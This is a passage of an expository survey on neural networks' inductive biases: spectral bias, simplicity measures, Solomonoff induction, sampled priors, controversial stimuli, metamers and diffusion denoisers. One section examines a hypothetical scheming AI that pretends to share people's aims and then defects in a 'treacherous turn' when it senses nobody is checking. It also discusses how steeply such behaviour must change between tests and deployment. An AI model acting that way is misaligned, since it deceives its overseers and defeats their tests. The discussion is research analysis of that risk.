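The representation basis still describes the networks' computation well. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes networks trained on such tasks as using a subset of the irreducible representations that varies with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues had found the same variation and concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand others. But networks can differ in this basis without differing in mechanism. The shuffles of five cards have 156 subgroups and only seven irreducible representations.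 Stander and colleagues found units for one subgroup that concentrated on one representation in some runs and on a different one in others, although the units behaved identically.

According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), researchers have spent more effort working out individual algorithms than comparing what different networks represent. A comparison of representations alone would have counted these units as different, and one of accuracy alone would have missed the disagreement.

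### What a small residual can hide

About 15% of the variation in the main network's scores lay outside the two representations that Chughtai and colleagues identified. They could ignore this residual because the test loss fell by 70% when they calculated it from those two representations alone, which means the residual was slightly harming the network's performance. In many other settings, a 15% residual would be alarming.

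They could check this because the task is finite. Five cards give 14,400 pairs of shuffles, and a computer can test all of them, so there are no untested inputs where the residual could matter. Stander and colleagues list access to every possible input among their advantages over anyone studying a real-world model. They also had a small network and a complete orthonormal basis, but still found it hard to be confident in their conclusions.

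A much smaller residual can be dangerous when some inputs are unavailable. Suppose a network computes z₁ + 10z₂ from two independent features, whose standard deviations in the training data are 1 for z₁ and 0.01 for z₂. Because z₂ varies so little there, a simplified model that keeps only z₁ leaves out about 1% of the function's squared size. If z₂ later varies as much as z₁, the same omitted term accounts for about 99% of it.

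In 2023, Friedman and colleagues called this kind of failure an "interpretability illusion": a simplified model matches the original network on familiar inputs but not after the data shifts. Methods that keep the directions of greatest variation are especially prone to this failure, because they discard features such as z₂ first. A good fit on training data is therefore evidence for a simplified model only on data of the same kind.

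A residual can also conceal rare behaviour. If two functions with outputs of +1 and −1 disagree on one input in 10,000, projecting one onto the other leaves a residual with only 0.04% of the original function's squared size. Nobody would investigate a residual that small, but the disagreement might be the only thing that matters about the function.

### Is a treacherous turn high-frequency?

Some people who worry about advanced AI fear exactly this kind of rare disagreement. A scheming AI would pursue its own aims while deceiving people into thinking that it shared theirs, and a **treacherous turn** is the moment when it stops cooperating because it no longer needs to pretend. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute one reason for expecting this, which is that a schemer could have many different goals while a well-behaved AI could have only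 benign ones. AISafety.info summarises another of their arguments, which concerns frequency:

1. Neural networks are biased towards low-frequency functions.
2. A treacherous turn is a high-frequency behaviour, because the AI acts one way in training and abruptly changes afterwards.
3. Neural networks will therefore fail to learn it by default.

The first premise has good support. Many experiments have found spectral bias, and according to AISafety.info, many architectures have a low-frequency bias even before training. Despite this bias, networks can still learn functions that change quickly. The network that Rahaman and colleagues trained on ten sine waves eventually learned the one with the highest frequency. Language models also routinely learn to change their answer when one word changes, which they must do to understand a sentence with "never" in it.

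The second premise is the weak one, because frequency has no meaning until someone specifies the inputs and the distances between them. A commenter on the AISafety.info article objects that it is unclear how to build a high-level concept such as deception out of low-frequency pieces and then judge whether the result is low-frequency. The commenter finds the rival claim, that maximising some goal has a short description, about equally vague.

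The frequency of a turn can be high or low depending on the coordinate. Suppose t measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how strongly a situation suggests that nobody is checking. If an AI cooperates when t is negative and defects when t is positive, its behaviour is a step function of t that changes once. If t is evenly spread, the slowest sine wave over this range accounts for 81% of the step function's squared size, so the turn is mostly low-frequency along this coordinate.

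When the cues are yes-or-no, a policy that changes abruptly can also have either a low or a high frequency in the parity basis. If the AI defects whenever one particular cue is present, its behaviour is a parity of one input, which has the lowest frequency possible for a non-constant function. But if it defects whenever an odd number of twenty cues are present, its behaviour has a very high frequency.

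A third description, in terms of goals, contains no turn. If the AI has one fixed goal, and cooperates when that serves the goal and defects when it doesn't, only its actions change between situations, so the function is constant in a basis of goals. Nobody has shown that a network's inductive bias applies to goals, or that it applies to a list of actions in the way the argument needs.

Spectral bias only decides between functions that fit the training data equally well. A network that always behaves well and one that misbehaves only outside the training data both fit. If tests differ only slightly from real opportunities to misbehave, the second network's behaviour has to change steeply between them, and spectral bias should count against it. The argument that spectral bias makes deception less likely therefore has some force when developers make tests very realistic. When tests are easy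 to recognise, the two kinds of situation are far apart, and a function that changes gradually is enough to separate them. The argument is a reason to measure how steeply a network's behaviour has to change between tests and deployment, but it isn't strong evidence that networks won't learn to deceive.

### Simplicity and the choice of language

A measure of simplicity that didn't depend on a basis would avoid many of these problems. The best-known candidate is **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns this into a method of prediction. It uses all programs and gives each program of ℓ bits a weight of about 2⁻ℓ, so shorter programs count for more.

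The loss on each prediction is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. The method guarantees that the total loss of a weighted mixture of predictors is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of any member with weight w. For a 20-bit program, the difference is at most about 20 bits, however long the sequence of predictions.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. One universal language can run programs written in another if it has an interpreter, so switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter. Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) argues that the choice of language still matters, although many people take the theorem to mean that it hardly does. For any one sequence, someone can choose a pair of languages that makes the difference in complexity as large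 as they like, even though the difference per symbol between two fixed languages approaches zero as a sequence grows.

The constant matters a lot for small datasets. Guessing 30 yes-or-no labels by tossing a coin gives a total loss of 30 bits. If a change of language adds 1,000 bits to the program that generates the labels, the guarantee allows a loss of over 1,000 bits, which is too weak to be useful for those 30 predictions.

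Sterkenburg argues that a preference for simplicity is empty without a stated language. Any set of probabilities corresponds to a code in which likelier outcomes have shorter descriptions. A learner that gives one function a probability of ½ and another 1/1,024 has, in effect, a language in which the first takes 1 bit and the second takes 10. If another learner swaps those probabilities, the lengths swap too, and both learners still prefer what is simple in their own language. Finding that a learner has a "simplicity bias" therefore doesn't rule out any preference unless the language is specified.

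Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method works. The method is guaranteed to eventually predict every computable pattern because it gives some weight to every predictor in a very large class, and one can construct the same family of predictors from starting points that have no obvious connection with short programs. The method is also incomputable, so any practical version loses this guarantee. And for any practical method, one can choose a universal machine that makes it count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg therefore advises researchers to identify their learner's particular bias and ask which data it suits.

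Ebtekar and colleagues, who cite Sterkenburg among the critics of treating Solomonoff induction as a gold standard, agree that description length depends on the language and that any probabilities can be described as a simplicity bias. In response, they give up absolute simplicity and ask how accessible something is from an **information vantage point**, meaning all the information that an observer already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long to write out, but a computer with an internet connection can fetch it with one short command, and a person who has memorised the play needs only its name to recall it.

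Formally, they give Solomonoff's universal computer a second input, q, that contains everything available to the observer, including other programming languages. They then prove that for any rival predictor with code p,

extra loss compared with the rival ≤ information in p about the data that is not in q, plus a constant

A rival program whose code contains the test answers can win by a large margin, but only because someone put the answers there. There is also a proof that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers. In the example of the points (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11), we can easily write a program that settles on the straight line after the first point. To settle on the particular cubic that also fits at that stage, a program would already need information equivalent to the other two points.

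This improves on the classical theory by replacing an arbitrary choice of language with a fact about the observer. An observer with a more suitable language can include it in q. The constant in the theorem depends only on the reference computer, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose a computer that keeps it small. But simplicity still depends on language, and they don't claim otherwise. Two observers with different information can both be right while disagreeing about which of two functions is more accessible.

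The papers disagree more sharply about what this means for neural networks. Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Part of this evidence is a proof that disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space correspond to functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They leave open whether this extends to a preference for short programs in general, and what it implies for practical training methods. Sterkenburg's argument about approximations applies here, because almost any system would count as a rough approximation for some choice of machine. The claim is informative only if researchers specify the machine in advance and use it to predict which functions a network will learn.

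It also wouldn't necessarily help a person read those functions. The fly network easily learned a function of one neuron because its wiring made single neurons accessible, and Dorrell and colleagues could recognise the function because they had plotted it on the same axes. A researcher who had only the rotated inputs would have found the same function harder to recognise.

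## Sampling a learner's preferences and measuring complexity

Researchers who can't recognise an individual function of many inputs can still study how a learner's preferences are distributed across functions. One method is to randomise a network's weights repeatedly and record which function it computes each time. The counts estimate the network's prior, which is the probability that it computes each function before it sees any data. Counting works only when there are very few inputs. For larger problems, researchers score functions for complexity, run chains of learners in which each trains the next, or fit a simpler statistical model to a set of trained networks.

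### Counting functions of seven inputs

A function that turns seven yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no has a table of 128 rows, so we can write it as a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded the resulting string each time. Some functions came up far more often than others, and the common ones were simple. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any of them twice would be less than one in 10²².

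Their measure of simplicity was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts how many new pieces a compression program needs when it builds a string partly by copying earlier stretches. The probabilities roughly obey

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the approximate description length of f in bits, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Like any measure of simplicity, K depends on a choice of language, and here also on the order of the rows.

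*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) explains why such a bound holds for many systems. Suppose a function comes up once in 1,024 draws. A short program could run through all the weight settings, work out how common each function is, and give shorter code words to the more common ones. This function's code word would be about ten bits long, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A function with no description shorter than 50 bits therefore can't be that common, provided the network itself takes few bits to describe.

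The steepness of the bias matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability instead falls half as steeply, like 2^(−K/2), adding 20 bits of complexity makes each function 1,024 times less likely. But there are about a million times as many functions at that complexity, so the group as a whole is about 1,024 times more likely.

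Mingard and colleagues produced both situations with tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but random weights overwhelmingly gave complex functions.

Both networks then trained on 64 of the 128 rows until they fitted those rows perfectly. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance on the other rows. The network with small initial weights generalised much better than the one with large initial weights on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets.

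### Predicting what training finds

Larger initial weights might also have disrupted training in some other way. To check that the prior was responsible, Mingard and colleagues predicted how complex the trained functions would be, using a formula that leaves out gradient descent altogether:

share of trained networks at complexity K ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)ᵐ

P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, and m is the number of training examples. The error ε is the share of the 128 rows on which a function differs from the target, so the function's chance of fitting all the examples is roughly (1 − ε)ᵐ. With 64 examples, a function wrong on one row fits about 61% of the time, and one wrong on a tenth of the rows fits about 0.1% of the time. For each level of complexity, the researchers averaged (1 − ε)ᵐ over the five closest functions to the target that they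 found. They searched all 276 million functions that differ from the target on at most five rows, plus a sample of others.

The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs, for three targets of different complexity and both sizes of initial weights. Most of this bias therefore seems to come from how weights map to functions, and gradient descent preserves it. But calculating ε requires the target, so the formula explains the results of training more than it forecasts them. It also predicts only the complexity of the learned function, not the function itself.

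Nobody can count functions of images even this roughly, so for 1,000 MNIST images, Mingard and colleagues used a score that estimates how densely class boundaries are packed around the images. Larger initial weights again made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate. Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the error factor for images, so the evidence for images relies on an analogy with the seven-input case.

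### Simple functions that rarely appear

The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple function is common. Solomonoff induction does guarantee this, because any output with a program of K bits gets a prior weight of at least about 2⁻ᴷ. A neural network can't run arbitrary programs, so a function with a very short description may still need a rare combination of parameter values.

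Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple but improbable outputs in all four systems they examined, including random polynomials and RNA folding. They also tested how accurately they could predict which of two outputs is more probable by choosing the simpler one. When random inputs had generated both outputs, the prediction was right 78% to 82% of the time. When they instead chose outputs with equal probability from all possible ones, accuracy was only 63% in the one system they had sampled thoroughly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

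Dingle and colleagues partly answer this by proving that all the outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10, that is about 0.2%. Outputs that far below the bound can only come from unusually simple inputs, which are rare. A random draw will therefore nearly always give a function near the bound, even if most functions are far below it.

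This answers the objection for random draws, but it doesn't tell us whether a learner will find a particular simple function. For example, the parity of all seven inputs has a string that begins 0110100110010110 in the usual row order. A compression program can build the whole string by repeatedly copying earlier stretches, so parity is simple by this measure, but standard networks learn it very badly.

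### The shortest logical formula

A complexity measure that matches the network's structure accounts better for parity. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) use formulas in disjunctive normal form, which join clauses with OR, where each clause joins inputs or their negations with AND. For example, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" becomes (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂). A formula's length is the number of times inputs appear in it, so this one has length 4. A function's complexity is the length of the shortest such formula for either the function or its negation.

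They pair this measure with a network whose first-layer weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit tests one clause and the output unit applies the OR, so a person can read the formula directly from the network. The formula's length is the number of non-zero weights in the first layer.

In this language, the parity of k inputs has length k × 2^(k−1), which is 32 for four inputs and 448 for seven. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) describes the experiments more fully. With four inputs, 100 million random draws found all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas were much more common, but parities were rarer than other functions of the same length. One reason is that a clause which leaves out any of the parity's inputs is true for both odd and even combinations, so a single hidden unit with such a clause prevents the network from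 computing parity. Many other functions can be built from a variety of clauses.

Mingard then trained networks with seven inputs by a method that tries random changes to the weights and usually keeps those that reduce the error. The networks eventually learned parities of up to four inputs but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven. On the seven-input parity, more data lowered test accuracy. Spectral bias probably explains this, since every row that differs from an unseen row in one input has the opposite label.

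A penalty on non-zero weights, the counterpart of weight decay in ordinary training, multiplies a function's probability by about e^(−λK), where λ is the penalty's strength and K is the length of the function's formula. With λ = 0.01, this factor is 0.73 for a formula of length 32 and 0.01 for one of length 448. With the penalty, the network recovered four-input parity exactly, as its shortest formula, which has eight clauses. Gradient descent may have a similar tendency without any penalty. *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs* (Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2022) studied formulas in which each input appears at most once, and found that trained units lined up with the clauses even though many other networks fitted the data perfectly.

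Formula length is easier to interpret than compressibility, but finding the shortest formula is NP-hard, so this is practical only for small problems. The earlier *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses a much cruder measure, the share of inputs for which a function returns 1. It proves that adding ReLU layers to very wide networks strengthens their bias towards functions whose share is far from half. By that measure, a function that copies one of seven input bits is as complex as the parity of all seven, since both return 1 for half of the inputs.

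A complexity score doesn't identify a function, because different functions can have the same score. For example, there are 35 parities of four inputs out of seven, all with a formula length of 32, and any two of them disagree on half of the rows of the truth table. The overall shape of the prior doesn't show which functions a learner prefers either. Mingard reports that across many architectures and datasets, a function's probability is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank (Zipf's law). Two learners could both follow this law while ranking the functions in opposite orders.

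### Random networks with continuous inputs

When inputs are continuous, there are infinitely many functions to count, but researchers can still score the complexity of random ones. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and evaluated them on a grid of points. They scored the resulting functions by the average frequency in a Fourier transform (weighted by coefficient size), the average order in a polynomial basis, and the compressibility of the outputs. The three scores agreed closely.

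| Feature of the network | Complexity of its random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low at any depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian units | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | No effect |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's activity to a standard size) | No longer depends on weight size |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Stays low at any depth |
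| Multiplying internal signals together | Rises |

Multiplying a ReLU's input by ten multiplies its output by ten, which leaves the shape of the function unchanged. Scaling up the weights of a tanh unit by the same factor turns its gentle slope into something close to a step. So not all neural networks have a preference for simple functions. Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies by making its weights the coefficients of sine waves. With random weights, its functions looked like noise. Gradient descent could fit it to data, but it was practically useless after training.

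The sine-wave network also helps separate the effects of architecture and training. Chiang and colleagues had found that networks with random weights generalised well if they happened to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this with an ordinary network but not with the sine-wave one. They also took an architecture biased towards simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, but training still didn't produce complex solutions.

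The random functions predicted some results of training. In one task, networks had to classify lists of whole numbers by the remainder when their sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the target oscillate faster, and ReLU networks generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other units solved all three versions when the researchers scaled up the units' inputs, and faster targets needed more scaling. But some types of unit failed at every scale, so complexity can't be all that matters.

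The evidence for larger models is more limited. Teney and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with random weights to generate sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and changing the activation function altered their complexity much as it had in the smaller networks.

### Learning a better bias

A follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for activation functions that suited particular datasets. Its method represents the activation function as connected straight segments and adjusts their heights after each training run to improve accuracy on held-out data. Every run starts from new random weights, so the function has to work across training runs, not just in one network.

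For classifying small images, the learned functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search began at ReLU, it ended near GELU, a widely used smooth variant. The gains were much larger when the same networks had to output the class as a number, for example 7 for a picture of a seven. The more complex trained functions tended to be more accurate in this version of the task, but not in ordinary classification.

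ReLU's bias also hurt performance in other settings. On 16 tabular datasets, plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap by allowing sharp jumps. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label during training. ReLU networks used only the digit and did no better than chance when it no longer predicted the label. With one learned activation, the networks relied more on the photograph, but they went back to relying on the digit with enough training. On 22 arithmetic tasks, a single activation learned from all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

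The best level of simplicity depended on the task, so it is hard to regard simplicity as good in itself. On photographs of house numbers, networks with equal scores on the path measure of complexity had different accuracies depending on their activation function. The search had evidently improved some aspect of the bias that this measure doesn't capture.

### Noisy parities in two architectures

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) varied a target's difficulty and its noise separately. Each target was the parity of half of the d inputs, and the network had to learn which half. Paren added noise by flipping some of the training labels. The experiments compared small transformers with multilayer perceptrons.

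With 8,000 examples, both architectures learned targets with d = 16 perfectly. The examples covered only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, so a vast number of other functions also fitted the data. A parity may be very rare among random networks, but training can still find it if the data rule out enough of the alternatives.

Beyond that size, more data helped the perceptrons but could harm the transformers. The table shows the transformers' accuracy for d = 18, first with 10,000 training steps and then with the number of steps scaled to the amount of data, so that each example appeared about 320 times.

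| Training examples | Fixed steps: training accuracy | Fixed steps: test accuracy | Proportional steps: training accuracy | Proportional steps: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and a fixed number of training steps, the transformer fitted the training data with the wrong function, which is a failure of inductive bias. With 80,000 examples, it couldn't fit the training data in the time allowed. This is a failure of optimisation, so it doesn't show which fitting function the transformer would tend to learn. Test accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two failures.

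When Paren added noise, the transformers were less affected by wrong labels than the perceptrons, which often memorised them, but more affected by the size of the parity. Paren attributes both findings to a stronger simplicity bias in the transformers. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, and only they used weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), which both discourage memorising.

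### Chains of learners

Iterated learning, in which each learner's answers become the next learner's data, estimates the learners' prior without access to their weights. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that, under certain conditions, the distribution of hypotheses in a chain of Bayesian learners with the same prior converges to that prior.

The proof rests on two sums. Suppose the current hypothesis h already follows the prior P(h). The data d that it generates then have the probability

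Σₕ P(h) P(d | h) = P(d)

The next learner samples a hypothesis h′ from its posterior, P(h′ | d), so the probability of h′ is

Σ_d P(d) P(h′ | d) = P(h′)

Therefore, if one learner's hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, the next learner's will be too. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, the distribution of hypotheses approaches the prior wherever the chain starts.

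Suppose hypothesis A has a prior probability of 80% and hypothesis B has 20%. Each generates one observation, "a" or "b", which matches the hypothesis's letter 90% of the time. If the first learner believes B, the second has a 37% chance of believing A. This chance rises to 77% after five steps and to 80%, the prior probability of A, after ten.

The learners must all have the same prior, interpret data the way earlier learners generated them, and sample hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. The last condition is easy to violate. If each learner in the example chose the more probable hypothesis, it would believe A after seeing "a" and B after seeing "b". The chain would then spend half its time on each hypothesis, and a researcher would conclude that the prior was 50–50.

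Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky ran such chains with people who were learning how one quantity depends on another. Most chains soon arrived at an increasing straight line, whatever relationship the first person saw. This is good evidence of a human bias towards such lines.

Jian-Qiao Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They used tasks such as predicting everyday quantities and placed each answer in the next prompt. The resulting priors broadly resembled people's. However, *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* found that language models sometimes answer almost deterministically even when their settings allow randomness, and that a chain of such answers can settle on a false prior, as in the 50–50 example.

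The weights don't change between prompts, so these chains measure a trained model's prior, not the inductive bias of its training procedure. To measure that bias, a researcher would have to train a new network at every step.

### Gaussian-process summaries

Li, Grant and Griffiths (2023) summarise a set of networks with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. They train many networks, record their outputs, and adjust the kernel until the Gaussian process makes those outputs as probable as possible. If the fitted kernel shows that outputs vary together strongly even at distant inputs, the networks' functions tend to vary slowly.

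This kernel comes from the behaviour of finite, trained networks, unlike the neural tangent kernel. Li and colleagues found that it captured known features of spectral bias and helped predict which architectures would generalise well on a dataset. Researchers don't have to read the individual functions, but they still have to choose a family of kernels, and the summary can only contain patterns that this family can express.

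A Gaussian process also represents only averages and relationships between pairs of inputs, so it can fail to capture even an extreme bias. For example, a learner that always produces a parity of some of its seven input variables, chosen at random, and reverses all the outputs half of the time can produce only 256 of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Its average output for every input is zero, and its outputs for any two different inputs are uncorrelated. The same is true of a learner that labels every input by tossing a coin, so the fitted Gaussian process would be the same for both. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare outputs on four inputs at a time, where the fourth is the product of the other three, position by position. The first learner's four outputs always multiply to 1, while the coin-tossing learner's do so only half of the time.

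## Designed inputs and predicted outputs

Comparing four outputs separates the parity learner from the coin-tossing learner only because the researcher chooses the fourth input to suit the suspected bias. With four random inputs, either learner's outputs would multiply to 1 about half the time. For image classifiers, a computer can search for revealing inputs even when nobody has a particular bias in mind. Researchers can also start from a proposed bias, calculate what a learner with that bias would produce, and compare this with the outputs of a trained network.

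### Images that two classifiers read differently

Accurate digit classifiers agree on nearly all ordinary digits, so these reveal little about how the classifiers differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, construct images on which two classifiers confidently give different answers. If classifier A should find a 7 in the image and classifier B a 3, the image's score is

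score = the smallest of A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3) and 1 − B(7)

where A(7) is the probability, according to A, that the image contains a 7. An image may contain several digits or none, so these probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Suppose A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.2 to 3, while B gives 0.85 to 3 and 0.1 to 7. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, and the score is 0.8. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient of the score, changing all the pixels slightly at each step. Golan and colleagues counted an image as controversial if it reached 0.75.

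The two-learner search of Dorrell and colleagues also maximises a difference, but it adjusts a whole labelling for untrained learners, whereas this search adjusts one image for classifiers that are already trained. Unlike a cue-conflict test, this search doesn't require anyone to think of the cues.

Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST classifiers in all 36 pairs. Thirty people looked at 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. When both classifiers were standard networks trained only to assign labels, the controversial images usually looked meaningless to people, so neither classifier had responded as a person would. One of the other classifiers had a separate model of each digit's appearance, and chose the digit whose model best explained the image. The controversial images for this classifier and a standard network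 were almost always recognisable digits, and people agreed with this classifier about which digit each image showed. It predicted the ratings best overall, but it did worse than the standard networks on ordinary digits. None of the nine predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

A second experiment, on CIFAR-10, is more informative about learners. The best predictor had the same architecture as one of the standard classifiers, so the architecture can't explain its advantage. The difference is probably due to its training objective, which also rewarded it for modelling which images are likely. However, unlike the standard classifier, it also adjusted its internal representation of each image over 20 steps before answering.

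A controversial image proves that two functions differ, but not how often they do. The search looks for the most extreme disagreement among all possible arrangements of pixels, and such images could be extremely rare. A failed search doesn't prove that two functions are the same, since the search can get stuck before it finds a disagreement. Golan and colleagues also used a single trained copy of each classifier, so some differences may come from the random seed rather than the learner. The number of searches for each pair of classifiers grows quickly with the number of classes, from 90 ordered pairs of digits to 999,000 ordered pairs for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

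### Images that a network treats as the same

A search can also look for a **metamer**, an artificial input that produces the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as some natural input does. All later layers then receive the same activity, so the network gives both inputs the same output. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated metamers from successive layers of over a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could recognise some of the metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance on them. Two networks for recognising spoken words gave similar results.

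The networks are therefore insensitive to differences that matter to people. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to cause errors, made metamers more recognisable to people than any other change Feather and colleagues tried, but it didn't eliminate the difference between networks and people. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), other networks can recognise metamers about as well as people can, and also have trouble with those from deep layers. Each network's invariances are thus partly specific to that network, and depend on both its architecture and its training data.

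A metamer is just one of a very large set of images. Suppose a layer computes 100 weighted sums of 784 pixels. An image can match all 100 sums and still vary freely along at least 684 directions. A gradient search that starts from noise changes the image only along the directions that affect the sums. The noise remains in all the other directions, which is partly why the metamer looks like noise.

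*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) gives evidence that the choice of search method matters in real networks too. Its method found images that the network treated as equivalent to the reference image, even though they were much further from it than metamers are. For deep layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more accurately than they recognised metamers. Looking only at the metamers would have given a misleading impression of what those layers ignore.

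### Networks that output pictures

A **denoiser** receives an image with random noise added and estimates the original. Its behaviour is easier to see than a classifier's because it outputs a whole image rather than a few numbers. A diffusion model generates new images by starting from pure noise and applying a denoiser many times, removing a little noise at each step.

For a finite training set, mathematicians can write down the denoiser with the lowest possible training error. It outputs a weighted average of the training images, where the weight of image xᵢ for a noisy input y is proportional to

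exp(−|y − xᵢ|²/2σ²)

and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the squared distances to the two nearest training images are 10 and 12, and all others are much further away. When σ² is 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. When σ² is 0.1, the nearest image gets over 99.99% of the weight. As the noise decreases, the average therefore settles on one training image, and a diffusion model with this denoiser could only copy its training set.

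A denoiser's training objective has a single best solution. Real diffusion models produce new images, so their denoisers must fall short of that optimum. Inductive bias therefore determines which imperfect solution the network reaches, rather than which of several perfect fits.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of face photographs and generated images from both, starting from the same noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks copied their own training sets. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which didn't closely resemble any image in either set. The same happened with photographs of bedrooms and with another architecture. A few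 pairs of images started out alike but diverged partway through generation.

This agreement is more informative than a low test error because it shows that the learned function hardly depends on which faces were in the training set. The function still depends on the training images being faces, and both sets came from the same collection, so the agreement doesn't show how much of the function comes from the learner.

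### A basis for each image

To see what the denoisers had learned, Kadkhodaie and colleagues computed the **Jacobian** at a given noisy image, which is a table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Their networks have no added constants, so the output equals the Jacobian times the input. The Jacobian is also approximately symmetric, which allows them to write

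f(y) = λ₁⟨y, e₁⟩e₁ + λ₂⟨y, e₂⟩e₂ + …

Each eₖ is a pattern of pixels, ⟨y, eₖ⟩ measures how much of it the noisy image contains, and λₖ is the fraction that the network keeps. These basis elements are images, so people can look at them, unlike Fourier modes and kernel eigenfunctions, which are functions of an image. The basis elements also change with the input, so each basis describes the denoiser near one image, and no single list of coefficients describes the whole function.

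For a basis pattern that the clean image contains in amount c, the best fraction to keep is c²/(c² + σ²). If the noise level σ is 1, this fraction is 0.9 when c = 3 and 0.1 when c = ⅓. A denoiser works well when a few patterns account for nearly all of the image, because it can then discard the rest along with their noise. In the face denoiser, the patterns were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth areas, and the network kept less of the higher-frequency waves.

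Faces may simply suit such patterns, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues also trained networks on data for which they knew something about the best basis:

- Artificial images had smooth regions separated by smooth contours. Mathematicians already knew that waves along contours are nearly ideal here, and as noise decreased, the networks' error fell at close to the best possible rate.
- Images of a disk varied in only five ways: two for position, one for size and two for brightness. When noise is low, an ideal denoiser keeps five patterns and removes all but 5/6,400 of the noise in an image of 6,400 pixels. The network kept those five but also some unnecessary waves along the disk's edge and in the background, so its error was higher than it needed to be.
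- Face images had their pixels rearranged, in the same way for every image. An ideal denoiser would do as well as before, since it could restore the order, remove the noise and rearrange the pixels again. The network did much worse.

The last two results are good evidence of a bias in the learner, because the data gave it no reason to keep extra waves on the disks, and rearranging the pixels removed no information from the face images.

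### Predicting each image

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from a proposed bias and derive the images it would produce. They assume two constraints, both suggested by convolutional networks. **Locality** means that each output pixel depends only on a small patch of the input around it. **Translation symmetry** means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network applies the same rule everywhere.

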